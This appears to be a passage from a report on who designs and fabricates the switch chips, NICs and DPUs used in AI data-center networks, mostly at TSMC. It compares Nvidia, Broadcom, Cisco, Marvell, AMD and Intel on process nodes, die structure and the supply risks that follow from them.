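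| Part of BlueField-4 | Who designs it | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Grace CPU die | Nvidia, using Neoverse V2 cores from Arm | TSMC, on 4N, if it is the same die as in Nvidia's Grace servers |
| ConnectX-9 network die | Nvidia | Unconfirmed, probably TSMC |
| 128 gigabytes of LPDDR5X memory | The memory maker | Unconfirmed. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are the main suppliers |
| 512-gigabyte solid-state drive | The drive maker and its chip suppliers | Unconfirmed |

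The first row is conditional because Nvidia has used the name Grace for more than one CPU. ServeTheHome noted at the announcement that the name covered both the server chip, with Neoverse V2 cores, and the processor in Nvidia's small GB10 desktop machine, which has different cores. At Hot Chips in 2026, Nvidia specified 64 Neoverse V2 cores for BlueField-4, which suggests the server chip. That chip has up to 72 working cores, so Nvidia could use dies in BlueField-4 that have a few faulty cores and would otherwise go to waste, though it hasn't said that it does.

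If BlueField-4 and the Grace CPU share a die, a shortage of Grace CPUs would also mean a shortage of DPUs. BlueField-4's memory and drive add suppliers that a plain NIC doesn't need. A fault at a memory plant can delay BlueField-4 even when TSMC has delivered all its silicon, although standard memory chips are easier to buy from a second maker than custom processors.

ServeTheHome found at Hot Chips that Nvidia also uses the name BlueField-4 for versions with one or two Vera CPUs and several ConnectX-9 chips, and suggested giving the versions separate names. Vera has 88 cores of Nvidia's own design, called Olympus, while Grace uses cores licensed from Arm, so two products sold as BlueField-4 can have processor cores from different design teams.

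The choice of processor in BlueField-4 affects how independent the DPU is of the server it protects. A Vera Rubin server's main processor is Vera, which uses Nvidia's Olympus core. A Grace-based BlueField-4 has a different core, so a flaw in Olympus would not automatically expose both the DPU and the server. A Vera-based BlueField-4 would use the same core as the server. Nvidia presented the Vera version for storage systems, where there may be no separate host to protect, but buyers still have reason to ask which version a quotation refers to.

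Each Vera Rubin server tray has eight SuperNICs and one BlueField-4 DPU. Counting the network part inside each DPU, a rack with 18 trays contains 162 copies of ConnectX-9 networking. ServeTheHome calls the DPU's network part "ConnectX-9-class", so it may not be the same die as the SuperNIC's, but even then the two probably share most of their circuit design.

### The switch inside the rack

NVLink Switch chips connect the GPUs within a rack, on a separate network that uses neither InfiniBand nor Ethernet. The Blackwell-generation chip has 50 billion transistors, and TSMC made it on its 4NP process, a close relative of 4N, according to Converge Digest. Its bandwidth is 7.2 terabytes per second, counting both directions. Measured like other switches, in bits and in one direction, that is 28.8 Tb/s, the same as a Quantum-X800 chip.

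The Rubin generation uses a new chip, the NVLink 6 Switch. ServeTheHome describes its SerDes as 400 Gb/s, twice the speed of those in Spectrum-6. Patel and colleagues explain that the new circuits send and receive at the same time over one channel, at about 200 Gb/s in each direction, where older ones needed a separate channel for each direction. The chip is therefore not evidence that Nvidia has a 400 Gb/s lane ready for its Ethernet and InfiniBand switches.

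ServeTheHome gives the new chip's bandwidth as 28.8 gigabytes per second, while Tom's Hardware gives 28.8 terabytes per second for a tray. Tom's Hardware must be right about the unit and is probably right that the figure is for a tray, because nine trays at that rate supply 259 terabytes per second, which is what 72 GPUs need at 3.6 terabytes per second each. Neither report names the foundry. The rack includes these switches whichever protocol connects it to other racks.

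### The chips by generation

The table gives bandwidth in one direction, except for NVLink. "Unconfirmed" means neither Nvidia's product pages nor the reports discussed above confirm the entry.

| Chip | Bandwidth | Transistors | Foundry | Process | Dies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2021–2023** | | | | | | |
| Quantum-2 | 25.6 Tb/s | 57 billion | TSMC | 7 nm | Unconfirmed | TweakTown |
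| ConnectX-7 | 400 Gb/s | 8 billion | TSMC | 7 nm | Unconfirmed | TweakTown, Wilson |
| BlueField-3 | 400 Gb/s | 22 billion | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Nvidia, Huang's 2021 announcement |
| Spectrum-4 | 51.2 Tb/s | 100 billion | TSMC | 4N | Unconfirmed | Wheeler |
| **2024–2025** | | | | | | |
| Quantum-X800 | 28.8 Tb/s | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | One | Patel and colleagues |
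| ConnectX-8 | 800 Gb/s | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | ServeTheHome |
| NVLink Switch (Blackwell) | 7.2 TB/s, both directions | 50 billion | TSMC | 4NP | Unconfirmed | Converge Digest |
| **2026** | | | | | | |
| Spectrum-6 | 102.4 Tb/s | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Nine | Patel and colleagues |
| ConnectX-9 | 800 Gb/s | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Nvidia |
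| BlueField-4 (Grace version) | 800 Gb/s | 126 billion | TSMC for the CPU, probably | 4N for the CPU, probably | Two | ServeTheHome, Tom's Hardware |
| NVLink 6 Switch | 28.8 TB/s per tray, both directions | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Tom's Hardware |

Samsung is the only serious alternative to TSMC for the unconfirmed chips, since Nvidia's annual report names both as foundries it uses. But all four chips with a reported foundry come from TSMC, and moving a network chip is particularly awkward. Its SerDes are partly analog circuits, which engineers tune to one process, so they have a strong reason to keep a working design on that process. Creative Strategies' *NVIDIA CES 2026* (2026) reports that Huang credited Nvidia's engineers in Israel with four of the Rubin platform's first six chips, so the same people may well be involved in several of the 2026 chips.

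The evidence that TSMC is the manufacturer is strongest for Quantum-X800. Nvidia announced it in March 2024 alongside the Blackwell NVLink Switch, which has the same bandwidth and which TSMC made on 4NP. TSMC very probably makes Quantum-X800 too, most likely on 4N or 4NP, which would put it in the same process family as Spectrum-4, Nvidia's previous-generation Ethernet chip.

The process used for Spectrum-6 and ConnectX-9 is less certain. TSMC makes the Rubin GPU at 3 nm, but the platform's other chips may not all be 3 nm. The Grace CPU in BlueField-4, for example, is probably a 4N part. Spectrum-6 could also combine a 3 nm central die with chiplets from an older process, so a buyer who asks Nvidia about it should ask about the central die and the chiplets separately. Otherwise, the answer may cover only one of them.

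## Who makes the switch chips of Broadcom, Cisco and Marvell?

Buyers who move away from Nvidia's switches usually end up with an Ethernet chip from Broadcom, Cisco or Marvell. TSMC makes Cisco's and Marvell's newest flagship chips at 3 nm, and very probably Broadcom's. Broadcom split its newest chip into five dies, while Marvell used a single die. Cisco hasn't made clear whether its chip has one die or several.

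Arista's 7060XE7 switches use Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, according to ServerNews' *СЖО и 1,6 Тбит/с на порт* (2026), and TechTarget reports that HPE's Juniper QFX5250 does too. A buyer who splits an order between Arista and HPE to spread risk could therefore get the same chip from both. Cisco designs its own Silicon One chips, but its Nexus 9100 switches use Nvidia's Spectrum, according to Narcisi's *OCP 2026* (2026), so a buyer who chooses Cisco to avoid Nvidia has to check the model number.

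### Broadcom's Tomahawk chips

Over three generations, Broadcom kept 512 lanes at the edge of its main switch chip and doubled the speed of each lane with each new chip. Tomahawk 4 runs each lane at 50 Gb/s, for a total of 25.6 Tb/s. TSMC makes it at 7 nm as a single die with more than 31 billion transistors, according to TechPowerUp's *Broadcom Ships 25.6 Tbps Network Switch on 7 nm Chip*. Tomahawk 5 went to 100 Gb/s per lane on TSMC's N5 process, and Tomahawk 6 went to 200 Gb/s at 3 nm.

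Tomahawk 5 is also a single die. The Next Platform suggests that Broadcom stayed with one die for as long as it could to limit heat and delay, even though this probably meant accepting a somewhat lower yield (the share of dies that work). Peter Del Vecchio, who manages the Tomahawk line, told Gazettabyte that the chip draws less than 512 watts, or under one watt per lane.

Broadcom moved from a single die to multiple dies with Tomahawk 6. A core die in the middle processes the packets and manages their queues, and four SerDes chiplets around it connect to the outside. In the version with 200 Gb/s lanes, each chiplet has 128 lanes. Nvidia arranged Spectrum-6 in much the same way, but with eight chiplets of 64 lanes each.

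Splitting the chip created a packaging problem for Broadcom's engineers. Del Vecchio said that no package on the market was close to the size they needed for more than 1,000 SerDes. They had to stop the package from warping and keep the signals leaving it clean. For the links between dies, they drew on Broadcom's experience building custom chips for other companies.

Broadcom released Tomahawk 6 later than its usual two-year schedule would suggest. Del Vecchio attributed the delay to market timing and denied any technical fault or difficulty getting access to a 3 nm process. A product manager would be unlikely to admit to either problem, so the denial is weak evidence that Broadcom had all the 3 nm capacity it wanted.

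### Two versions around one core

The second version of Tomahawk 6 has 1,024 lanes of 100 Gb/s. Broadcom can use the same core die in both versions because the core handles 102.4 Tb/s either way. If the second version also has four chiplets, each must carry 256 lanes at 100 Gb/s, or 25.6 Tb/s, the same as 128 lanes at 200 Gb/s.

Slower lanes reach further over copper cable and suit accelerators and optical modules that already work at 100 Gb/s per lane, according to Broadcom's launch announcement, reproduced in insideHPC's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 102.4 Tbps Switch* (2025). Del Vecchio said demand was too strong to release one version before the other.

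The shared core lets Broadcom make one stock of core dies and decide later which chiplets to put around them. A shortage of core dies would hold up both versions, while a shortage of one kind of chiplet would hold up only the version that uses it. A customer who buys some of each version is still exposed to any flaw or hidden circuit in the core, which handles every packet.

Nobody appears to have published a teardown of Tomahawk 6. TechInsights identified Tomahawk 5's process from its die, but its *Broadcom Tomahawk 6 Ushers in the Terabit Ethernet Era* (2025) came out a day after the newer chip's launch and only comments on the announcement. The evidence that TSMC makes Tomahawk 6 is still that Broadcom describes the chip as "3 nm" and buys nearly all its outsourced wafers from TSMC.

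The next chip, Tomahawk 7, should double the bandwidth again to 204.8 Tb/s. In June 2025, The Next Platform expected it in about two years and the 409.6 Tb/s Tomahawk 8 perhaps two years after that. Broadcom doesn't appear to have launched Tomahawk 7 by early December 2026, which fits that schedule.

### Tomahawk Ultra

Broadcom also launched Tomahawk Ultra in July 2025, mainly for scale-up networks and supercomputing, where InfiniBand is strong. It has the same 51.2 Tb/s bandwidth as Tomahawk 5, but Broadcom designed it for low latency, which the company gives as 250 nanoseconds. Ram Velaga, who runs Broadcom's switch business, told Reuters that TSMC makes the chip at 5 nm.

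Tomahawk Ultra has the same pin layout as Tomahawk 5, so equipment makers can adapt existing boards. It can also add up accelerators' results in the switch, as Nvidia's Quantum switches do with SHARP. A buyer who replaces Quantum with Tomahawk Ultra and uses this feature still has to trust the switch to add correctly.

### Jericho, Ramon and links between sites

In a Tomahawk network, the NICs schedule the traffic and help spread it over the available routes. Broadcom's Jericho family does this in the switches, so the NICs can be simpler. Jericho chips serve as the leaves, and a companion chip called Ramon serves as the spine.

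When a packet arrives, the first Jericho chip puts it in a queue reserved for its exit port and sends the Jericho chip that controls that port a request to transmit. The second chip approves only as much data as the port can carry. Once the request is approved, the first chip cuts the packet into small cells and spreads them over all the Ramon chips, and the second chip reassembles the packet. Data enters the middle of the network only when the far end has room for it, so there is much less congestion.

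This gives buyers more choice of NICs but less choice of switches. The cells use Broadcom's own format, so a buyer can't put a Cisco or Marvell spine between Jericho leaves. The network also needs two Broadcom designs, and a shortage of either would delay it.

Jericho chips are also used in links between data centers because they have deep buffers, the memory that holds packets while they wait. If the network must not lose packets, the amount of buffer memory a switch needs depends on the length of the cable.

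Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of glass fiber. If a switch runs short of buffer space and sends a pause signal to another switch 100 kilometers away, the signal takes half a millisecond to arrive. The sender keeps transmitting during that time, and the fiber already held another half a millisecond of data when the signal left, so the receiver needs room for a full millisecond of traffic. At 800 Gb/s, that is 100 megabytes for a single port, compared with 100 kilobytes over 100 meters inside a building.

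Cisco's G300, a switch chip used inside data centers, has 252 megabytes of buffer in total. That is ample for short links but enough for only two and a half ports on 100-kilometer links. A 51.2 Tb/s chip with half its capacity on such links would have 32 of these ports and need 3.2 gigabytes of buffer.

A switch die can't fit that much memory, so designers of deep-buffer chips place stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside it. One stack can hold 16 gigabytes or more but can't keep up with a 51.2 Tb/s chip on its own, so the switch keeps short queues on its own die and moves only the long ones to HBM.

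SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, and most of it goes into AI accelerators. A buyer who links several sites through Jericho switches therefore competes with accelerator makers for HBM as well as for TSMC's wafers.

Broadcom introduced Jericho 3-AI, a 5 nm chip with eighteen 800 Gb/s ports for servers, in 2023. In August 2025 it introduced Jericho 4, a 3 nm chip with 51.2 Tb/s of bandwidth. Broadcom says Jericho 4 can carry RDMA traffic more than 100 kilometers without losing packets. TSMC probably makes both chips, for the same reasons given for Tomahawk 6.

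### Cisco's Silicon One

Cisco divides its Silicon One chips into series by use. It describes the G series as switches for AI clusters and the P series as chips for core routers and for links between separate networks. Three more series serve general-purpose switches, routers and office networks. All five series share a basic architecture and the software kit that controls them.

The common architecture and software are convenient for a network operator, but the operator also comes to depend on them. A company might use G-series chips for training traffic and P-series chips between sites, assuming that a fault in one network wouldn't affect the other. A mistake in the common architecture or software could appear in both.

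Cisco's G200, from 2023, has 512 lanes of 100 Gb/s, for a bandwidth of 51.2 Tb/s. Cisco announced it as a 5 nm chip. TSMC probably makes it, since TSMC makes its successor and changing foundries between the two would have meant a lot of extra work for Cisco.

That successor, the G300, doubles the lane speed to reach 102.4 Tb/s. The chip's data sheet (Cisco, 2026) doesn't give the foundry, the process or the number of dies. Techzine discussed the chip with Martin Lund, who heads Cisco's hardware group, and reports that TSMC builds it at 3 nm. The Stack also names TSMC and 3 nm. Both outlets were covering the same Cisco conference in Amsterdam, so both reports probably come from Cisco itself, which is a good source on who makes its chips.

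Techzine is less reliable on cooling. It says the G300 runs so hot that it needs liquid cooling, but Narcisi reports that Cisco also sells air-cooled G300 systems.

Three reports from October 2026 on the same Cisco announcement disagree about how many of the chips the company is shipping. Wheatley (2026) writes in *Cisco Systems scales programmable AI network capacity with new silicon* that the G300 is going to customers "at volume". Narcisi says only that the first systems are shipping, and ServerNews' *Cisco представила чип-коммутатор Silicon One G302 с пропускной способностью 51,2 Тбит/с* (2026) describes trial shipments. Narcisi's version is the safest because it matches Cisco's February target of shipping the first systems in the second half of the year. A buyer who needs thousands of these switches soon would do well to get a delivery date in writing.

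Cisco also announced the G302 in October, a 51.2 Tb/s chip for the switch at the top of a server rack, and plans to ship it before the end of 2026. It matches the G200's bandwidth with only 256 lanes, each running at 200 Gb/s. Reports on the G302 don't give its manufacturing process, but Cisco's existing 200 Gb/s SerDes are 3 nm circuits, so it is most likely a 3 nm chip, unlike the 5 nm G200.

Cisco's P200 competes with Jericho 4. It also handles 51.2 Tb/s and has deep buffers, and Cisco says it is shipping to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest clouds. Cisco's description omits the foundry and the process. Earlier deep-buffer Silicon One chips had HBM in the package, so the P200 probably depends on the memory makers too.

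### Cisco's own SerDes

Cisco designed the G300's SerDes itself. When it launched the G200, Cisco said it had begun investing in high-speed SerDes seven years earlier and had soon concluded that the industry would have to change how receivers work. Signals arrive badly distorted at high speeds, so Cisco's receiver uses an analog-to-digital converter to measure the voltage many billions of times a second, and digital logic then recovers the bits. Digital logic shrinks better than analog circuits, so this kind of SerDes gains more from a new manufacturing process.

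Specialist firms license SerDes designs to many chipmakers, so two rival switches could contain the same design and share any flaw in it. Cisco, Broadcom and Marvell each develop their own SerDes, so their flagship chips probably have no SerDes design in common. The chips may still share smaller licensed blocks and TSMC's cell libraries, and their engineers may have used the same design software.

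Cisco also emphasizes that customers can reprogram the chip after installing it, using P4, a language for describing how a switch should handle packets. The G200 now supports the first Ultra Ethernet specification, which came out years after Cisco designed the chip. Reprogramming lets an operator work around some flaws without replacing hardware, but it also means an attacker who loads an altered program can redirect traffic without needing access to the foundry.

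### Is the G300 one die?

Cisco describes the G300's 102.4 Tb/s as coming from "a single device" and its SerDes as "on-chip". Neither phrase shows whether the G300 has one die or several, since Broadcom calls Tomahawk 6 a single chip even though it has five dies.

The Network DNA (2026), a networking blog, calls the G300 a monolithic die but gives no source. Lund told Techzine that manufacturers can't currently build chips much larger than this one. That suggests a monolithic die at the reticle limit, but it would also fit a core die at that limit with chiplets around it.

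Marvell, however, says that its T100 uses a single piece of silicon "unlike other 102.4T switches". Cisco had already announced the G300 when Marvell wrote this, so the claim implies that the G300 has several dies. But Marvell was advertising a competing product and may not know how Cisco built its chip.

The large buffer is only weak evidence against a single die. Its 252 megabytes require about 2 billion memory cells. At 0.021 square micrometers each, the size in TSMC's N3E process, the cells cover about 42 square millimeters. Even if the supporting circuits doubled that area, the buffer would fill about a tenth of the 858 square millimeters available. Marvell has also shown with the T100 that 512 fast lanes can fit around one 3 nm die.

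The evidence slightly favors a single-die G300, but not enough for a buyer to rely on. A shortage of capacity for joining dies wouldn't directly affect a single-die G300, but a chiplet-based one would be as exposed as Tomahawk 6 and Spectrum-6.

### Marvell's Teralynx

Marvell got the Teralynx line by buying the start-up Innovium in 2021. The current volume product is Teralynx 10, a 51.2 Tb/s chip that TSMC makes at 5 nm. Morgan reports that production ramped up in 2024.

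The T100, which Marvell announced in June 2026, has 512 lanes of 200 Gb/s on a single 3 nm die. Rishi Chugh, who runs Marvell's switch business, told Morgan that TSMC makes the die and that it is up against the reticle limit.

Chugh said that keeping the SerDes on the main die cuts power consumption by 25 per cent. Packets cross between dies fewer times in the T100 than in Spectrum-6.

The drawback of a single die is lower yield, because one defect may ruin the whole chip. Morgan thinks Marvell partly addressed this by adding spare SerDes. Almost one in six of the 608 lanes Morgan counted could fail and the chip could still be sold.

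By a rough calculation, the spares might cut the silicon Marvell uses for each good die from 2,020 square millimeters to about 1,570. At the UCIe Consortium's illustrative defect rate, about 42 per cent of dies at the reticle limit have no defects. If SerDes cover 30 per cent of the die and the spares make up for every defect there, only the other 600 square millimeters have to be perfect, and about 55 per cent of dies pass. Two good half-size dies would still use less silicon, at 1,320 square millimeters, but the gap is much smaller than it would be without spares.

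The 30 per cent figure is an assumption, and Marvell hasn't published its yields. Designers can also add spare rows of memory, which would improve yields further. Spare rows do little for a defect in the packet-processing logic, so Marvell still has to pay for more wafer area per chip than a vendor with smaller dies would. When 3 nm wafers are scarce, Marvell therefore gets fewer switch chips from the same allocation.

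Marvell may not be able to keep using a single die for another generation. It says further gains will depend on faster SerDes and better packaging (Liu, 2026, *Marvell says SerDes and packaging are key hurdles in switch chip development*). The T100 is already at the size limit, so a 204.8 Tb/s chip would need either much denser circuits or more than one die. Using more than one die looks more likely, because SerDes and on-chip memory now shrink little from one process to the next.

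### Who was really first?

Vendors often claim in their announcements to be the first or only maker of something. These claims are worth checking against each other, because a buyer may take "only" to mean that no alternative exists.

The evidence supports Broadcom's claim to have shipped the first 102.4 Tb/s switch chip. Broadcom began shipping samples of the chip, Tomahawk 6, in June 2025. Wheeler told Gazettabyte that Nvidia was the only other company to have announced a switch of that capacity at the time. Nvidia had scheduled production for 2026. Converge Digest has since reported that Tomahawk 6 is shipping in production volume.

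A year later, Marvell announced the availability of the "industry's first" 102.4 Tb/s switch "purpose built" for AI and cloud data centers. The claim to be first depends on the words "purpose built", and Broadcom had described Tomahawk 6 in much the same way. The announcement also overstated the chip's availability. In mid-July Morgan wrote that the T100 would start sampling "any day now", so customers were still waiting for their first test chips.

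In February 2026, Lund said, according to Techzine, that only Cisco, Nvidia and Broadcom could produce networking silicon at this level. Marvell's announcement four months later made that claim outdated.

Broadcom's slide deck *High Performance Ethernet* (2025) calls Tomahawk 5 the only monolithic 51.2 Tb/s switch on the market. The Next Platform repeats the claim and says all the others used chiplets. But Marvell introduced Teralynx 10 in March 2023 as a monolithic 5 nm chip. Broadcom's claim is probably wrong, since Marvell knows how many dies its own product has.

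Marvell's claim that Teralynx 10 has the lowest latency of any 51.2 Tb/s switch also seems doubtful. Marvell gives the T100's typical latency as about 400 nanoseconds and says this is 20 per cent lower than Teralynx 10's, which puts Teralynx 10 at about 500 nanoseconds. Broadcom's figure for Tomahawk Ultra, another 51.2 Tb/s switch, is half that. The two companies may measure latency differently, but their methods would have to differ greatly for Marvell's claim to hold.

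The power figures are harder to compare. Marvell says the T100 typically draws under 1,000 watts, up to 25 per cent less than competing chips. Del Vecchio says Tomahawk 6 draws "well below 1,000 watts". If Tomahawk 6 drew 900 watts, the T100 would have to draw 675 to be 25 per cent lower, but Marvell has published only the upper limit. Marvell may be comparing the T100 with a different rival, or with Tomahawk 6 under a different load. A buyer can compare the two reliably only by running the same traffic through both switches.

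Cisco calls its 8223 router, which has a single P200 inside, the world's first 51.2 Tb/s deep-buffer fixed router. Broadcom had announced Jericho 4, a deep-buffer chip with the same bandwidth, two months earlier. Cisco's claim can still be true, because Broadcom sells the chip and Cisco was describing a finished router.

In June 2025, Broadcom believed it was six months to a year ahead of competing chipmakers, which turned out to be a fair estimate. Cisco announced the G300 eight months later, and after 13 months Marvell was about to send out samples of the T100.

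### The same node at the same bandwidth

For 51.2 Tb/s switch chips, Broadcom used TSMC's N5 for Tomahawk 5, Marvell used TSMC's 5 nm process for Teralynx 10, and Cisco used a 5 nm process for the G200. Nvidia's Spectrum-4 uses 4N, which belongs to the same process family. Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco all moved to 3 nm for their 102.4 Tb/s chips. TSMC makes the G300 and the T100, according to their vendors, and very probably makes Tomahawk 6.

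Each vendor had to double the bandwidth without doubling the power, and each apparently decided that only the newest available process would do. As a result, the three competitors depend on one foundry and, in each generation, on one process family, although their chips may come from different plants and use different versions of the 3 nm process.

Relying on the same foundry limits how much a second vendor can help. In TechTarget's coverage of the G300 launch, one commentator presented Cisco's chip as an alternative to Broadcom's at a time of supply problems. It can serve as one if Broadcom has sold out, made a design mistake or put another customer first. But a shortage of TSMC's 3 nm wafers could also affect Cisco, which needs the same wafers.

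Because their die structures differ, the two chips are exposed to slightly different supply problems. A shortage of capacity for joining dies would delay Tomahawk 6 but needn't delay the T100. Poor yields on very large dies would affect the T100 most, but could also affect Tomahawk 6 if its core die is large.

In the table, "unconfirmed" means that neither the vendor's statements nor the reports discussed above settle the point. The last column describes the evidence for the foundry and node only.

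| Chip | Bandwidth | Foundry | Node | Die structure | Shipping status | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Broadcom** | | | | | | |
| Tomahawk 4 | 25.6 Tb/s | TSMC | 7 nm | One die | Shipping | Good: TechPowerUp and TechInsights agree |
| Tomahawk 5 | 51.2 Tb/s | TSMC | N5 | One die | Shipping since March 2023 | Very strong: die analysis by TechInsights |
| Tomahawk Ultra | 51.2 Tb/s | TSMC | 5 nm | Unconfirmed | Shipping since July 2025 | Good: Velaga's statement to Reuters |
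| Tomahawk 6 | 102.4 Tb/s | TSMC, very probably | 3 nm | Core die and four SerDes chiplets | Shipping in volume | Node strong, from Broadcom. Foundry inferred by The Next Platform |
| Jericho 3-AI | 14.4 Tb/s to servers | TSMC, probably | 5 nm | Unconfirmed | Shipping | Node good, from Broadcom. Foundry inferred |
| Jericho 4 | 51.2 Tb/s | TSMC, probably | 3 nm | Unconfirmed | Shipping since August 2025 | Node good, from Broadcom. Foundry inferred |
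| Ramon 3 | 51.2 Tb/s | TSMC, probably | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Shipping | Weak: inferred from Broadcom's other chips |
| **Cisco** | | | | | | |
| G200 | 51.2 Tb/s | TSMC, probably | 5 nm | Unconfirmed | Shipping | Node good, from Cisco. Foundry inferred from the G300 |
| G300 | 102.4 Tb/s | TSMC | 3 nm | Unconfirmed, possibly one die | First systems shipping since October 2026 | Good: Techzine's interview with Lund |
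| G302 | 51.2 Tb/s | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed, probably 3 nm | Unconfirmed | Due by the end of 2026 | Weak: inferred from its SerDes |
| P200 | 51.2 Tb/s | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Shipping to hyperscalers | None |
| **Marvell** | | | | | | |
| Teralynx 10 | 51.2 Tb/s | TSMC | 5 nm | One die, according to Marvell | Shipping in volume | Good: Morgan, and Marvell for the node |
| Teralynx T100 | 102.4 Tb/s | TSMC | 3 nm (N3E is a journalist's guess) | One die near the reticle limit | Sampling expected from July 2026 | Good: Morgan's interview with Chugh |

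## Who makes the NICs and DPUs that compete with Nvidia's?

AMD, Broadcom, Intel and Marvell all sell alternatives to Nvidia's network adapters, and the largest cloud companies have designs of their own. Every endpoint in a cluster needs a NIC, and AI networks rarely mix NICs from different vendors, so a company that replaces Nvidia's switches with Broadcom's may still have an Nvidia adapter beside every GPU.

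Most of the competing NICs and DPUs whose process is known are 5 nm chips. TSMC makes Intel's E2200 and Marvell's Octeon 10, the two whose foundry is best documented, and it probably makes most of the others. Intel's use of TSMC is surprising because Intel has its own factories, which could in principle make its network chips.

### AMD's Pensando chips

AMD bought the start-up Pensando in 2022 and still uses the name for its network chips. Pollara and Vulcano are NICs for the scale-out network, and Salina is a DPU for the front-end network. Pollara runs at 400 Gb/s and was already shipping in 2025, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Vulcano 800G NIC Coming* (2025). Vulcano runs at 800 Gb/s.

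AMD's Helios rack uses both Vulcano and Salina. Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* describes three Vulcano NICs for each of the rack's 72 GPUs, or 216 per rack. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has 144 ConnectX-9 NICs for the same number of GPUs.

AMD leaves the switches to Broadcom and other partners, as ServeTheHome's *AMD Pensando Pollara 400 UltraEthernet RDMA NIC Launched* points out. AMD's *Scaling Out Future-Ready AI Infrastructure*, a product guide for Vulcano, uses Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 in its worked example of a 32,000-GPU network. A buyer who moves from Nvidia to Helios may therefore go from one network vendor to two.

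Vulcano makes it fairly easy to change the switches later. In one mode, the NIC varies a value in each packet's header so that a conventional switch's fixed formula sends successive packets along different routes, with no special features or extra configuration on the switch. In a second mode, the NIC selects the exact route. In a third, the switch selects it and the NIC puts the packets back in order on arrival. Changing the NICs is harder because both ends of a connection have to use compatible versions of RDMA.

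AMD is less open about who fabricates these chips. AMD's *High-Performance Front-End Networking* says in a footnote that Salina uses "AMD Pensando 5nm process technology", but AMD has no fabs. The foundry is probably TSMC. AMD has told investors that it depends on TSMC for all its processor and GPU wafers at 7 nm or smaller, though that statement doesn't cover network chips. Pollara and Vulcano very likely come from TSMC too, but their process is unconfirmed.

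### Broadcom's Thor and Marvell's Octeon

Broadcom's current NICs are the 400 Gb/s Thor 2 and the 800 Gb/s Thor Ultra. Broadcom (2025) announced Thor Ultra in October 2025, and Telecompetitor's *Broadcom Introduces 800G NIC and New Ethernet Switch* reported that samples were available at the time.

Both are 5 nm chips. ServeTheHome's *Broadcom Thor Ultra Ethernet NIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) adds that Thor Ultra has 2.4 billion transistors in a package 27 millimeters square. Broadcom also showed a photograph of the die in which the packet buffers, a small processor and the programmable packet engines are visible. None of this identifies the foundry. As with Tomahawk 6, the reason to think it is TSMC is that Broadcom buys nearly all its outsourced wafers there.

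A customer who buys both Tomahawk 6 and Thor Ultra therefore depends on one design company and probably one foundry, but on two process families. A shortage of 3 nm wafers would delay the switches but not the 5 nm NICs, and the customer couldn't use the NICs without the switches.

NICs are small, but a cluster needs so many that together they can use as much silicon as its switches. At the transistor density of Nvidia's Hopper GPU, which TSMC makes in the same process family, Thor Ultra would cover about 24 square millimeters. The real die is probably larger, because SerDes circuits are less dense than a GPU's logic. The 800 Gb/s version of AMD's example network has 64,000 NIC connections and 1,500 switches, or about 43 NICs per switch. Even at 24 square millimeters each, 43 NICs would total more than 1,000 square millimeters, compared with 858 for a die at the reticle limit.

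The choice of NIC can also determine which version of Tomahawk 6 a buyer needs. Thor Ultra has eight lanes of 100 Gb/s, which match the version with 1,024 lanes of the same speed. AMD pairs its custom Vulcano boards with the version that has 200 Gb/s lanes. A shortage of one version's SerDes chiplets could therefore delay a cluster built around one NIC but not the other.

Marvell sells the Octeon line of DPUs, which are also used in firewalls and mobile-phone networks. When it announced Octeon 10 in 2021, Marvell unusually named both the manufacturer, TSMC, and the process, 5 nm. The chip uses Arm's Neoverse N2 processor cores.

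### Why Intel doesn't make its own

Intel calls its DPUs infrastructure processing units, or IPUs. The E2100, code-named Mount Evans, runs at 200 Gb/s. Its successor, the E2200, code-named Mount Morgan, runs at 400 Gb/s.

Intel fabricates most of its products itself, but its annual report for 2025 says that an external foundry makes its IPUs, on process nodes that vary by product. The report doesn't name the foundry. ServeTheHome's *Intel IPU E2200 400G DPU at Hot Chips 2025* (2025), written during Intel's presentation, identifies the E2200 as a TSMC N5 chip. Together, the two sources are strong evidence that Intel didn't fabricate the E2200 itself, because Intel is subject to rules against misleading investors and would be unlikely to credit an outside foundry with a chip it had made.

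Intel hasn't publicly explained this decision for the IPUs in particular, but it has given general reasons for using outside foundries. The oldest concerns products such as Wi-Fi modules and Ethernet controllers, the chips inside ordinary NICs. Pann (2021), in *Expansion of Intel's Foundry Partnerships is a Critical Piece of IDM 2.0*, explained that Intel had long sent these products to other foundries because they used mainstream processes, so Intel could keep its most advanced lines for processors. At the time, outside foundries handled up to 20 per cent of Intel's product volume, and Intel was among TSMC's largest customers.

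That reason fits a simple NIC better than it fits the E2200, which uses a fairly advanced process. Intel says more generally in its annual report that it uses outside foundries when they have an advantage in cost, performance or schedule, and that in recent years it sometimes did so because it had no comparable process ready.

The dates suggest this happened with the E2200. TSMC began volume production at 5 nm in 2020. Intel 4, the first Intel process to use extreme-ultraviolet lithography, reached high volume only in 2023. Engineers planning a chip for 2025 would have had to choose a process several years earlier, when TSMC's was established and Intel's was late.

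The E2200's processor cores may have been another reason Intel chose TSMC. Arm, which designed them, had spent years getting its designs to work on TSMC's processes. Intel had built its factories for its own product teams, and only a few years ago began adapting them for outside customers, who expect standard design tools and ready-made circuit blocks. A team that wanted Arm cores and fast SerDes would have found more of what it needed at TSMC. This is an inference, but it would also explain why Intel didn't wait for its own process.

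A buyer therefore can't avoid TSMC by choosing an Intel IPU. Intel could make a later IPU in its own fabs, but it would have to redo the layout for its own process and find the capacity. Tan and Zinsner (2026), in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, told investors in July that demand for Intel's products was outpacing its growing supply, especially for server processors. Making IPUs in-house would take wafer capacity from those processors.

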